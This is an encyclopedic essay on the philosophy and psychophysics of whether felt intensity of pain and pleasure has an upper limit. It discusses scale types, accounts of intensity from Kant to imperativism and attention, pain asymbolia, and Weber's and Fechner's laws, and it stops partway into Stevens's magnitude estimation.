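# Whether the intensity of conscious experience is bounded, and what could bound it

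## What it means for felt intensity to have a limit

Conscious experiences differ in strength. A metal plate held against the skin feels warm, then hot, then painful as it heats up, and the pain grows as the plate gets hotter. At some temperature the pain stops growing because the burn destroys the nerve endings or the person faints. If the nerves kept working and the person stayed awake, the pain might keep growing as long as the heat did, or it might reach a level that no pain could exceed. The same question arises for pleasures, sounds and lights, and for the experiences of nonhuman creatures. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and evolutionary theorists have all addressed this question, as have psychophysicists, who study by experiment how sensations depend on their physical causes. Much of their disagreement depends on what "strength" and "limit" mean.

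### What felt intensity is

A being has conscious experience when there is something it is like to be that being. The philosopher Andrew Lee contrasts this with a rock, which has a colour, a shape and a density but no feelings or point of view. Felt intensity is how strong an experience is, at a moment, for the one who has it. Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, describes someone who stubs a toe while late for work. At first the pain is so strong that the person can attend to nothing else. Over the next seconds its felt intensity falls and thoughts about work come back, though it is still a sharp pain in the same toe. Morales argues that all experiences share a single magnitude of this kind, which rises from zero, so that a headache and a joy differ in strength along the same dimension. The definition of felt intensity does not require this. Pains might have one sort of intensity and sounds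 another, each with its own limit or with none.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Many psychologists picture it as an axis with a neutral point in the middle. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, gives the example of a person eating bread who enjoys the first four slices, is neutral about the fifth and sixth, and finds it painful to stuff in bread past the seventh. Valence can change while the sensation stays equally strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* points out, a person may sometimes enjoy a normally pleasant sensation less, or not at all, although its quality and intensity remain much the same. Morales collects clinical cases of the same kind. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report that they feel a prick about as strongly as anyone else but do not find it unpleasant. Dental patients given the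 painkiller fentanyl reported that electrical stimulation of the nerve felt less intense than it did without the drug, but just as unpleasant. A limit on how strong a burn feels as a sensation would therefore not automatically limit how bad it feels, and a limit on unpleasantness would need a separate argument.

Felt intensity also differs from stimulus intensity, the physical strength of whatever causes the experience. Morales cites experiments in which people busy with a demanding task reported weaker pain from a painful stimulus than people who attended to it. Amputees with phantom limb pain feel pain in a limb that no longer exists, so nothing can be pressing on it or burning it. The pain from the hot plate may therefore have a limit even if the plate can always get hotter. If that pain did level off, some other cause might still produce a stronger one.

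Duration is separate from intensity. A steady ache that lasts a week is at no moment stronger than the same ache lasting an hour. The extra days add to the quantity of experience, which is the total after counting intensity, duration and the number of experiences. Quantity can grow for as long as time goes on, even if intensity never rises. Morales, who has chronic pain in mind, lists duration among the things that contribute to the strength of a pain. A long illness may well wear a person down until each moment hurts more than it did at the start, but the duration is then a cause of the greater intensity, not part of it. (Duration here means clock time. How long an experience feels raises further problems.) Adding more people with headaches likewise increases the quantity of pain without making any one headache stronger.

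Felt intensity also differs from how awake a creature is. A patient going under an anaesthetic is only partly awake, but *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on The Brains Blog, insists that it is definitely like something to be partly awake. A drowsy person with a severe toothache can feel something more intense than an alert person staring at a grey wall. Philosophers also dispute whether some creatures are more conscious than others overall. Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* argues that this depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply degrees. Even if some creatures are more conscious in this sense, they could be so without having stronger pains.

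### Three questions about limits

The question of whether felt intensity has a limit can be understood in three ways. The first is whether a particular mind has a maximum, an intensity it can reach but not exceed. The second is whether there is a uniform bound, a single limit that no possible mind could exceed. The third is whether the concept of intensity itself rules out endless growth.

The concept of probability includes a maximum, 1, which stands for certainty, while the concept of length includes no maximum. If felt intensity resembles probability, a uniform bound follows from what intensity is, whatever brains are made of. This would be the case if, for instance, felt intensity were a share of something finite, such as attention, since no share exceeds the whole. For pleasure, a bound would also follow from a maxim of Epicurus that Knutsson quotes: "The limit of pleasure is reached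 with the removal of all pain." If felt intensity resembles length, any limit must come from something else, such as the workings of nervous systems or the laws of physics.

It is fairly easy to argue that felt intensity has a maximum in a single human brain. Suppose the brain has a finite number of states that differ in how they feel, and that all of them can be ranked by intensity. Then one state ranks highest, or several tie for highest, just as any finite list of numbers has a largest entry. This argument doesn't show how intense the maximum is, which could be a little above a bad toothache or far beyond anything anyone has ever felt. The argument also assumes a finite number of states, so it needs further premises if brain activity varies continuously.

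Suppose all the same that every possible mind has a maximum. A uniform bound does not follow. Imagine an endless series of possible minds, in which the first can feel pains up to strength 1, the second up to strength 2, and the *n*th up to strength *n*. Every mind in the series has a maximum, and yet no number is a limit for all of them, because whatever number anyone proposes, some later mind exceeds it. The two claims differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

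- For every mind *m* there is some limit *B* such that *m* can feel nothing stronger than *B*.
- There is some limit *B* such that, for every mind *m*, *m* can feel nothing stronger than *B*.

*B* can differ from one mind to the next in the upper line, but must be the same for every mind in the lower line. Inferring the lower line from the upper makes the same mistake as inferring that someone is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. So evidence about human beings, however good, cannot by itself establish a uniform bound.

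Intensity can also be bounded without having a maximum. Suppose a mind could feel pains of strength 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, always a little stronger but never as strong as 1. Its pains would all be weaker than 1, but there would be no strongest pain it could feel. Similarly, a body with mass can always go a little faster but can never reach the speed of light.

The question matters to ethicists because of a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a passage reprinted in the Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019), he imagined utility monsters, beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than the others lose. His target was utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, which seems to require everyone else to give everything to the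 monster. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as an ordinary life, that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, and that a case nobody can imagine cannot test a moral principle. That may be fair, but it leaves open whether such a being is possible. If there is a uniform bound close to the human maximum, no being could be a utility monster through the intensity of its pleasures alone. If there is no uniform bound, perhaps one could, and there might equally be beings whose suffering outweighs everyone else's. Even a low bound would not rule out every utility monster, however, because Parfit observes that a vast population with lives barely worth living can have the same effect through its size.

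### Order, differences and ratios

The examples above gave strengths as numbers, but scientists have long disagreed about what such numbers mean. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, describes a British Association committee that spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members disagreed as much at the end as at the start. One of them held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to that of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add sensations together. Stevens thought the disagreement was about the word "measurement". He argued that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without making the scale worse.

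The numbers on an ordinal scale only give a ranking. Stevens's example is the scale of mineral hardness, whose numbers we could replace with any others in the same order. If felt intensity is merely ordinal, we can say that one burn hurts more than another, but it is meaningless to ask how much more.

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales of temperature, and a formula of the form *x′ = ax + b* converts one to the other. Their zero points are conventions, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

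A ratio scale also has a true zero, and its values can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. "Twice as intense" means something only if felt intensity has a ratio scale.

The classification rests on a principle that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) also explains using inches and centimetres. Both units are equally legitimate, so a researcher should rely only on what stays the same between them. Stevens was thinking of statistics such as averages, but the principle also applies to claims about limits.

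The top of a pain scale is the highest rating a patient can give, not evidence that pain itself has a limit. Hospitals commonly ask patients to rate pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst possible pain. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) note that clinicians can make good use of such ratings while assuming only that a higher number means more pain, for example to track whether a patient is getting better. Economists who study wellbeing often also assume that an 8 is exactly twice a 4, and that the step from 9 to 10 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Neither interpretation of the ratings shows that pain has a limit.

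### Limits that survive a change of numbers

Suppose a researcher ranks an endless series of pains, each stronger than the last, and labels some of them 1, 9, 99 and 999. A colleague who prefers smaller numbers replaces every label *x* with *x*/(1 + *x*).

| | No pain | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's number, *x* | 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Colleague's number, *x*/(1 + *x*) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

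The new numbers keep the same order as the old ones. As *x* grows, 1/(1 + *x*) shrinks, so *x*/(1 + *x*), which equals 1 − 1/(1 + *x*), grows. But the researcher's scale has no upper limit, while the colleague's never reaches 1. The change is also reversible, since *y*/(1 − *y*) recovers the original numbers. And zero stays at zero, so agreeing on what it is to feel no pain does not help the two of them choose between the scales.

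If order is all there is to felt intensity, then "pain can grow without limit" and "pain can never reach 1" describe the same facts.

Whether a mind has a maximum felt intensity has a definite answer even if felt intensities can only be ranked, because relabelling them without changing their order leaves the strongest one at the top. If the strongest pain a mind can feel is labelled 99 on one scale and 0.99 on another, it is the strongest on both. Whether there is a strongest experience among all possible minds also has a definite answer, provided that the experiences of different minds share a single ranking. A mind with no maximum can still have a bound that doesn't depend on the labels, if another mind can have an experience stronger than any of its own. Suppose one mind's pains run 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and another mind can have a pain stronger than all of them. That pain stays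 above the others under any relabelling that preserves the order.

The relabelling can create or destroy only a bound that no experience in any mind reaches. Such a bound is a fact only if differences or ratios of felt intensity are real. On the researcher's scale, the step from 9 to 99 is more than eleven times as large as the step from 1 to 9. On the colleague's scale, the first of those steps is less than a quarter as large as the second. If felt differences have sizes, the two scales cannot both represent them correctly. An interval scale allows us to multiply all the numbers by the same factor and shift them by the same amount, but these changes can never turn an endless scale into a finite one.

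Physicists can measure motion by speed, which has an upper limit, or by rapidity, which puts moving bodies in the same order but has no upper limit. The speed of light is still a real limit, because speed is distance divided by time, and both of those have ratio scales. Anyone who claims that pain approaches a ceiling without reaching it needs to identify what plays the role of distance and time. Luce and Narens (1981) listed loudness and brightness among the bounded variables, along with probability and relativistic velocity, and warned that such variables raise problems for measurement theory that nobody yet fully understood.

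Narens (1981) uses a stricter definition of an ordinal scale, which rules out the colleague's move. It allows only order-preserving changes that keep the scale's range of numbers the same, and *x*/(1 + *x*) shrinks a range of all the positive numbers to the numbers between 0 and 1. Under this definition, rescaling cannot add or remove a bound. But as Narens remarks, anyone who assumes that a certain type of scale is the proper one is already making implicit "empirical" assumptions about the thing measured. A psychologist who decides in advance that pain runs from 0 to 1 is assuming that pain is bounded.

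Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment that would do more than rank experiences by intensity. An experimenter adds tiny amounts of pain to a participant who starts in a neutral state, and counts one each time the participant notices a change. The experiment ends when the participant passes out or can notice no further difference however much pain the experimenter adds. The result is a count of just noticeable differences, or JNDs, the smallest changes that a subject can reliably detect. They offer it as an answer to critics who say that the width of a pain scale is as arbitrary as the choice between metres and millimetres. It partly answers them, because the number of steps a person notices doesn't depend on the units of the scale. But the count measures the mind's resolution, which is how many different intensities it can tell apart, and not its range, which is the distance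 between its weakest and strongest experiences. Two minds with the same range might divide it into 50 steps or into 500, so inferring the range from the count requires assuming that every step feels equally large. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also concede, in discussing another objection, that extra pain too slight for a person to notice as an increase may still be unpleasant. If so, the count could end while the pain was still growing.

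## What felt intensity could be, and which accounts imply a limit

If a pain can grow without the person noticing, its intensity must be something more than what the person notices. Some philosophers treat intensity as a basic feature of experience that nothing else explains. Others identify it with how severe the damage represented by the pain is, how strongly the person wants the pain to stop, or how much attention the pain takes up. Henri Bergson denied that sensations come in larger and smaller amounts. The choice of account matters because damage, desire and attention have different limits, if they have any.

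### Intensity as a basic feature of experience

Immanuel Kant held in the Anticipations of Perception, a chapter of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), that sensations have intensive magnitude, which we grasp all at once. An extensive magnitude, such as the length of a line, has parts, and we grasp the whole by putting the parts together. A vivid red can fade by degrees until nothing is left, but it is not made up of fainter reds. Kant also held that between any degree of a sensation and zero there is always a smaller degree.

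This argument concludes that a sensation can always get weaker, which leaves open whether it can get stronger without limit. If Kant is right, though, a sensation has infinitely many possible intensities, so we cannot infer that there is a strongest one from the fact that every finite list has a largest entry. There could still be a strongest one, just as a door can pass through infinitely many positions and still open only so far.

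Morales holds that all experiences share a single magnitude, similar to Kant's, which he calls mental strength. His main argument is that strong experiences of one kind weaken experiences of other kinds. A person lost in a daydream, for example, may stop noticing the room. By contrast, whether we see red or blue makes no difference to which notes we can hear. He thinks it would be hard to explain why a stronger pain weakens a sight if their strengths had nothing in common. He also argues that strength is not simply brightness or loudness, since some people can vividly imagine a dim candle.

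Pain and vision might instead interfere with each other because both need the same limited machinery in the brain, even if they share no felt quantity. Morales predicts that people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, will get less pain relief from trying to picture something than vivid imagers do, even if both groups try equally hard. That result would show that effort alone does not explain the relief, but it would not rule out the shared machinery, because vivid imagers presumably use more of it.

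Morales says that mental strength rises from zero "to a given measure", but he names no highest measure. He also writes that it is almost as if a person's total mental strength at a moment has to be shared among all the experiences of that moment. If that total were fixed, no single experience could exceed it. But this remark fits badly with two of his other claims. He holds that we can rank experiences by strength but probably cannot say that a toothache is twice as strong as a headache. Sharing out a total requires adding strengths together, and ranks cannot be added. He also allows that we can have two pains at once without either weakening the other, which we would not expect if both drew on a fixed total.

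Kant was less cautious about ratios. Later in the *Critique* he suggests that one could construct the degree of the sensation of sunlight from about 200,000 illuminations by the moon. He also came close to a definition that would imply a limit. Morales quotes a passage from his lectures in which a representation makes a great impression when it has inhibited many others. Morales also quotes a commentator's gloss that a very great pain makes a person deaf and blind to everything else. If the intensity of a pain were the number of other experiences it suppressed, a pain that suppressed all of them would be as intense as that person's pain could be at that moment. But the same pain would then count as weaker in someone with fewer other experiences to suppress, which is hard to believe. Suppression is better understood as an effect of intensity, in which case it implies no limit.

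### Bergson's denial that sensations have magnitudes

In *Time and Free Will* (1889), Bergson argued that talk of stronger and weaker sensations rests on a confusion. One length is greater than another because it contains the shorter length and something more, he reasoned, but a severe pain does not contain a mild pain plus a remainder. He imagined holding a pin in the right hand and pushing it deeper into the left. The left hand feels first a tickle, then a touch, a prick, a pain at one point, and finally a pain that spreads. Bergson thought these were different sensations rather than growing amounts of one sensation. In his view, we mistake them for growing amounts because we feel the right hand pushing harder and read that effort into the sensation in the left.

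If he is right, asking whether pain has a limit makes no more sense than asking which colour is the highest.

One reply is that a thing can exceed another without containing it. Diamond is harder than chalk because it scratches chalk and chalk does not scratch it, but diamond contains no chalk. This is why Morales, like Kant, classes felt intensity as an intensive magnitude. Bergson knew of this notion and thought it evaded the difficulty, because he could not see what "more" meant where nothing contained anything else. However, people agree on the order of the sensations in his example and will accept the tickle to avoid the spreading pain, while nobody orders green and blue in that way. Knowledge of the cause cannot fully explain the ordering of sensations, because someone can tell that a headache is getting worse without knowing what is causing it.

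Bergson compared a worsening pain to a symphony in which more and more instruments join in, as more and more of the body becomes involved. The number of body parts involved is a quantity, and it is limited because a body has only so many parts. So even Bergson's substitute for intensity has a limit in any given body, although he would deny that any one sensation had reached a maximum.

### Intensity as represented severity

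Many philosophers think that an experience feels as it does because of what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view of pain as increasingly popular but still controversial. In Brian Cutter and Michael Tye's version, a pain represents a type of disturbance in part of the body, including how intense the disturbance is. On this view, a burn hurts more than a graze because the pain represents a worse disturbance, and phantom limb pain is a mistaken representation, like a hallucination.

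The best argument for the view is its simplicity. Klein and Martínez defend a rival theory in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, but they grant that because many facts about the world vary in magnitude, it is easy to see how pains could vary too if they represent such facts.

The difficulty is finding something in the world that varies as pain does. In *Pain Intensities*, Soland considers the temperature of an object touching the skin. Heat starts to hurt at roughly 108 °F (42 °C), and felt intensity rises steeply at that point. If felt intensity represented temperature, 108 °F should feel only a little more intense than 106 °F, just as 106 °F feels only a little more intense than 104 °F.

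Perhaps the pain represents damage instead, since damage need not rise in step with temperature. Gray (2014), in *Pain, Perception, and the Sensory Modalities*, points out that many pains come before any damage and are useful because they make us pull away in time. A theorist could say that pain represents either present or imminent damage. Tye cannot easily say this, because he holds that an experience represents the property that causes it, and that an either-or property causes nothing. "Disturbance" would cover both cases, but Gray thinks the term is too vague to explain much.

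Morales uses the effects of distraction to argue against representationalism. Suppose an injury has a severity of 5, and a distracted person feels a pain of 3. A representationalist can say that the distracted person represents the injury inaccurately. But then distraction should sometimes make people feel a pain of 7, and it doesn't. Morales calls a bias in one direction bizarre. It may be less strange than he thinks, since a distracted person counting cars will miss some but will seldom count extra ones.

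If feeling more intense pain were the same as representing greater severity, a finite number of pain states would give a nervous system a maximum intensity of pain, but would not limit how high that maximum could be. Suppose that a nervous system has a hundred pain states, each representing a different severity. One of them represents the greatest severity, but the number of states does not determine how great that severity is. An alarm with only two states, on and off, can represent the destruction of a city, and the single symbol ∞ can represent something endless. A finite system can therefore represent any severity, including unlimited severity. On this view, a creature with a single pain state could suffer more than any human being, provided that the state represented something bad enough.

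Representationalists can avoid this result by restricting which representations count. On Tye's view a pain can represent only what causes it, so its intensity could not exceed the worst disturbance that a body can undergo while its nerves still work. Whether this limit is the same for every body depends on how we measure severity. If severity is the amount of damaged tissue, larger bodies allow worse pains, and no single limit covers all possible bodies. If it is the danger to life, the limit for every body is certain death. But on this measure pains would misrepresent severity most of the time. A kidney stone can be agonising although it is seldom fatal, and some deadly cancers cause no pain for years.

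A doctor reading a scan may also represent a patient's injury as very severe without feeling any pain. A representationalist will answer that the representation has to be sensory and play the right role in the mind. This answer is reasonable, but it suggests that a pain's strength may depend on that role rather than on the severity represented.

Gray instead concludes from these problems that the function of pain is to signal when a stimulus has become too intense. Sensors for warmth and cold respond more strongly as the skin moves further from its normal 30–36 °C. At about 44 °C and about 18 °C their responses drop sharply and other nerve cells, called nociceptors, take over. Gray adds that the pain need not represent how intense the stimulus is, only that it matters to us. His theory sets a threshold at which pain begins but does not imply an upper limit on its intensity.

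### Intensity as the strength of a desire

A single limit for all pains, or for all pleasures, requires that they belong on one scale, and it isn't obvious that they do. Moen cites several philosophers who doubt it because sunbathing on a quiet beach feels nothing like drinking a cold beer on a hot day, and grief feels nothing like a bee sting. If pleasures have no feeling in common, they can hardly differ in how much of that feeling they contain.

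One way round the problem is to define pleasure and pain in terms of desire. On Chris Heathwood's theory, which Moen discusses, a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if the person having it wants it, for its own sake, to be occurring at that moment. Pains are sensations that the person wants to stop. The sensations can feel completely different from one another because they share an attitude towards them. Since desires vary in strength, we can use them to rank a grief against a burn. Intensity here means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, not how strong the sensation is.

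Moen rejects the theory because he thinks it gets the explanation backwards. We want pancakes because they taste good. If tasting good just meant that we wanted the taste, "I want pancakes because they taste good" would mean only that we want them because we want them. He also thinks that we can feel a mild pain without wanting it to end, and that a pleasant surprise can please us before we have had time to want anything. A defender might reply that the desire begins at the same time as the sensation and is too weak or too brief for us to notice. That helps with the mild pain and the surprise, but it doesn't answer the objection that the theory gets the explanation backwards.

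If the theory is true, whether pain has a limit depends on what the strength of a desire is. One answer is that a desire's strength consists only in winning out over other desires. If all of a person's desires became ten times as strong, the same ones would win and the person would act as before, so on this view nothing would have changed. Strength then has a limit, because the strongest desire a person can have is one that defeats all the rest. The other answer is that each desire has a strength of its own, perhaps some amount of brain activity, which explains why it wins. In that case the person's pains really would be ten times as bad, and any limit would come from the brain rather than from the theory.

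Moen's own solution is to compare pleasure to the loudness of sounds, an analogy he takes from Shelly Kagan. A symphony, rainfall and birdsong sound very different, but all three vary in volume. Volume is a way sounds vary, not an extra sound. Similarly, Moen argues, pleasure and pain are opposite directions on a single dimension along which experiences vary. He contrasts this with Jeremy Bentham's view that each experience produces a separate feeling of pleasure or pain, which he compares to an inner gauge with one needle that moves up and down. Such a gauge cannot explain how someone can enjoy a bar of chocolate while feeling pain from a pinched finger.

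An inner gauge might well have a maximum, which would be the same for every kind of pleasure. On Moen's view, all kinds of experience share one ranking, but their maximums may differ. He doubts, for example, that the sensation of a burn could ever be pleasant, so some kinds of experience may reach only part of the dimension. The smell of a rose might have a low maximum and being in love a high one. His argument for a single ranking does not settle whether the dimension itself has a limit.

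### Intensity as the rank of a command

Imperativists think that a pain is a kind of command from the body. *Imperativism* (2015), a post on The Brains Blog, gives the command the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E is a type of action and P represents the pain's intensity. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command not to walk on it, and the pain of a worse sprain is the same command with a higher priority.

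Cutter and Tye object that urgency is not part of a command's content, since "Please stop that" and "Stop that!!!" are commands to do the same thing. Klein and Martínez reply that those two sentences differ in politeness, which is not part of the content, whereas intensity is. Their model for intensity is Autovon, a Cold War telephone network built to work during a nuclear attack. Callers could press an extra key to set a call's precedence, and the network would cut off lower-precedence calls to let a higher-precedence one through. A call's precedence thus included instructions about how to treat other calls.

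On their account, a command likewise ranks possible outcomes, including those in which someone disobeys it for the sake of something else. If a pain in the foot and a pain in the hand both rank tending the foot above tending the hand, the pain in the foot is more intense. Two possible pains in the same ankle command the same thing, so Klein and Martínez compare them using a third aim, such as catching a bus. If one pain ranks resting the ankle above catching the bus and the other does not, the first is more intense, so long as no other aim reverses the comparison.

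Pain might have a highest priority level, as calls on the Autovon phone network did. A pain would reach that level when its relief ranked above all the person's other aims. If intensity is only this ranking, no pain could be more intense for that person.

We can infer little from this maximum about how much such a pain hurts compared with someone else's. A snail may have so few aims that a modest pain could outrank them all, while a parent's pain would have to outrank the safety of a child to reach the maximum. It seems wrong to conclude that the snail and the parent must then suffer equally. Klein and Martínez could say instead that the two pains are incomparable, since they already accept that some commands are incomparable. If one person tells you to raise money for Oxfam and another tells you to repaint your office, there may be no fact about which command is more intense. But if the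 pains of different minds cannot be compared, it makes no sense to ask for a single limit on all of them.

Klein and Martínez also describe a richer structure that would allow ratios. If one pain ranks its relief level with *n* units of some good, and another ranks its relief level with 2*n* units, the second is twice as intense. Nothing then prevents *n* from increasing without limit, unless the good stops mattering after a certain amount. The idea that pains are commands is therefore compatible with both limited and unlimited intensity.

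### Intensity as a share of attention

Soland proposes that the sensory intensity of a pain reflects how much attentional processing the brain gives to its representation of the painful stimulus. This would explain why intensity rises steeply at the point where heat starts to hurt, because painful stimuli draw far more attention than harmless ones. It would also explain why demanding tasks make pains weaker and why chronic pain makes people worse at demanding tasks. In support, Soland cites brain research showing that the network of regions that responds to painful stimuli also responds to harmless ones. Several researchers now think that this network registers how much a stimulus stands out, not pain as such. Soland (2022), in *Does Loudness Represent Sound Intensity?*, similarly takes loudness to depend on how much attention a sound receives.

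Accounts of this kind suggest a simple argument for a limit:

1. The felt intensity of an experience is the share of some resource, such as attention, that the experience takes up.
2. The resource is finite.
3. No share is larger than the whole.
4. So no experience can be more intense than one that takes up the whole resource.

Step 3 is arithmetic, and step 2 is plausible for any brain. For a mind to have a maximum in the strict sense, a single experience must also be able to take up all of the mind's attention. If some attention always has to go to breathing or balance, the strongest possible experience would take up less than all of it, or experiences might come ever closer to taking up all of it without doing so. Intensity would still be bounded in either case.

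The argument depends almost entirely on step 1, and in particular on the word "share". Consider a small mind with 10 units of attention and a large mind with 1,000, both completely absorbed by pain. If intensity is the fraction of attention that the pain takes up, the two pains are equally intense and no possible mind could feel a stronger one, which would be a uniform bound. If intensity is the amount of attention, the large mind's pain is a hundred times as intense. Each mind then has its own limit, but no single limit applies to all minds unless something restricts how much attention a mind can have. Soland writes of the "amount" of processing, which suggests the second reading, though her argument does not require her to choose.

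Experiments on distraction cannot easily show whether intensity depends on the fraction of a person's attention that an experience takes up or on the amount, because the two rise and fall together as long as total attention stays roughly the same. Total attention drops when someone with a mild backache is falling asleep. Sounds and thoughts fade until the ache is nearly all that is left. The ache then takes up a larger fraction of the remaining attention, but it does not become agony. This counts against the view that intensity depends on the fraction, and so against the reading that gives a uniform bound.

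Meditation on the breath is a harder case for both readings. The faint feeling of breath at the nostrils may receive nearly all of the meditator's attention, and it stays faint. Morales similarly notes that giving a weak pain your full attention does not normally make it excruciating, and that distraction will probably not remove an excruciating pain altogether. Soland could answer that deliberate concentration is not the kind of processing she has in mind, but she would then need to say which kind is and why a faint sensation could never get all of it.

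Burgess (2026), in *Pains You Can't Ignore*, answers the meditation case by identifying the intensity of a pain with the degree to which it demands involuntary attention. A meditator chooses to attend to the breath, whereas a toothache takes attention whether or not the person wants to give it. But the attention demanded can exceed the attention available, just as a bank's customers can together demand more money than the bank holds. Two pains that each take up all of a person's attention might therefore still differ in how much they demand, and we could tell them apart by how large a distraction it would take to draw attention away from each. So this change makes the account more believable, but the account no longer implies that intensity is limited because attention is finite.

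Other share accounts replace attention with control over behaviour. Pain, hunger, fear and curiosity compete to control what an animal does next, and the intensity of each might be its share of that control. A pain that fully controls a snail has the same share as a pain that fully controls a human. As with attention, whether the two are equally intense depends on whether intensity is a fraction or an amount.

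### Pain asymbolia and the two intensities of pain

A share of attention and a share of control might measure different things. Pain has a sensory intensity (how strong the sensation is) and an affective intensity (how unpleasant it is). People with pain asymbolia appear to feel the sensation without the unpleasantness.

Carrothers (2023), in *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, reviews the clinical reports of pain asymbolia. Researchers attribute the condition to brain damage. It appears in adulthood and differs from congenital insensitivity to pain, in which people never feel pain. In 1940 Hemphill and Stengel described an asymbolic patient who did not try to get out of the way of a lorry, although he later admitted hearing its horn. In 1988 Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda reported on a patient who did not learn to avoid painful stimuli and did not react to spoken or visible threats. The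 philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that such patients keep the whole sensory side of pain but lose the whole affective side.

If Grahek is right, a strong sensation can occupy a person's attention while having almost no control over what they do. A limit on attention would then limit how strong a pain feels, but unpleasantness could have a higher limit or none. Soland's proposal covers only sensory intensity, and she says that affective intensity needs its own account.

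The condition is hard for imperativists to explain. If a pain is a command and its intensity is the command's priority, an asymbolic patient is receiving a high-priority command and ignoring it. Colin Klein explains this by saying that these patients no longer care about their bodies, so the command does not motivate them. Carrothers replies that the patients' own testimony shows that some of them still care. *The Imperative View of Pain* uses cases in which pain and unpleasantness do not occur together to argue that there must be more to pain than a command.

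Gray doubts that asymbolia separates the two intensities. He suggests that the patients have a raised threshold for pain, so stimuli that used to hurt them no longer do. He thinks they still regard what they feel as pain because it remains very intense, and he expects people to disagree about whether they are right. Carrothers defends a similar view. Some evidence fits it. Berthier and his colleagues noted that their patient tended to underrate the intensity of the pain and did not complain about it. But a higher threshold for heat and pinpricks would not by itself explain why a man ignores a lorry's horn, and his behaviour looks more like a general indifference to danger.

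Hypnosis, like asymbolia, supports the case for two intensities. Soland cites an experiment in which hypnotic suggestion changed a pain's unpleasantness independently of its sensory intensity. Morales describes the separation under hypnosis as more modest than in asymbolia. It still shows that the two intensities can vary independently over part of their range, but not that a pain could keep getting more unpleasant after its sensory intensity had stopped increasing.

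## How scales of sensation are built, and whether they measure feeling

To find out whether a pain has stopped getting stronger, we need a scale of felt intensity. Psychologists have built such scales mainly by counting the smallest changes that people can detect, or by asking people for numbers that match the strength of what they feel. The two methods lead to different formulas, and critics have long doubted that either describes feelings at all.

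### Weber's law

A person who can only just tell a 100-gram weight from a 104-gram weight will usually fail to tell 200 grams from 204. At 200 grams the smallest noticeable change is 8 grams, and at 500 grams it is 20. These figures, from Appalachian State University's lecture notes *October 22, 1850*, illustrate Weber's law, which states that the just noticeable difference (JND) is a constant fraction of the starting stimulus. For small lifted weights the fraction is about 4%. The law is named after Ernst Weber, who had people compare weights and drawn lines in the first half of the nineteenth century.

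Weber's law is only an approximation. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* (2011) that psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that it fails outside a middle range of stimuli. It is therefore unreliable for the strongest stimuli, which matter most to the question of whether the intensity of experience has a limit.

The size of a JND also depends on a convention. When two weights are very close, people pick the heavier one slightly more often than chance, and they do better as the gap widens. Researchers often call a gap "just noticeable" when people are right 75% of the time, but any figure between 50% and 100% would do. If errors follow a bell curve, a standard of 60% gives more than twice as many JNDs between the same two weights as 75% does. So an experimenter who counts the noticeable increases in a participant's pain will get a different total for each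 standard.

### Fechner's logarithmic law

Weber's law is about whether people can tell stimuli apart, not about how strong their sensations are. Gustav Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), connected the two. The usual derivation of his law has three steps:

1. Let *I*₀ be the weakest stimulus that a person can detect, and let *k* be Weber's fraction. The stimulus one JND above *I*₀ is *I*₀(1 + *k*), and the stimulus *n* JNDs above it is *I*₀(1 + *k*)ⁿ.
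2. The number of JNDs between *I*₀ and a stronger stimulus *I* is therefore *n* = log(*I*/*I*₀) / log(1 + *k*).
3. Suppose that the sensation is zero at *I*₀ and that every JND adds the same amount, *c*, to it. Then the strength of the sensation is *S* = *cn*, which equals *K* log(*I*/*I*₀), where *K* is the constant *c*/log(1 + *k*).

Weber's law gives steps 1 and 2. Step 3 adds the assumption that every JND is an equal step in feeling. With a Weber fraction of 4%, it takes about 18 JNDs to get from 100 grams to 200, and about 18 more to get from 200 to 400. If all JNDs feel equally large, each doubling adds the same amount of felt heaviness. The dol, a unit of pain from the 1940s, depends on the same assumption.

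Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that Fechner never used JNDs to derive his law. In their reconstruction, he assumed that how different two stimuli feel depends only on the ratio between them. Going from 100 grams to 200 and then from 200 to 400 must feel like the same total change as going straight from 100 to 400. So the felt effect of doubling, added to itself, must equal the felt effect of quadrupling. Among functions without wild jumps, only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way. This derivation is valid, but it also depends on an assumption about feeling that Weber's experiments do not establish.

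### Stevens's magnitude estimation

Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, rejected the assumption that all just noticeable differences (JNDs) feel equally large. He measured loudness in sones, where a 2-sone tone is meant to sound twice as loud as a 1-sone tone. People confuse tones of 100 and 101 sones more often than tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, even though the first pair is further apart in sones. On the sone scale, then, a JND between loud sounds is a bigger step in loudness than a JND between faint ones. But the scale itself comes from people's judgements of how many times louder one sound is than another, so a follower of Fechner who distrusts those judgements can reject the example.

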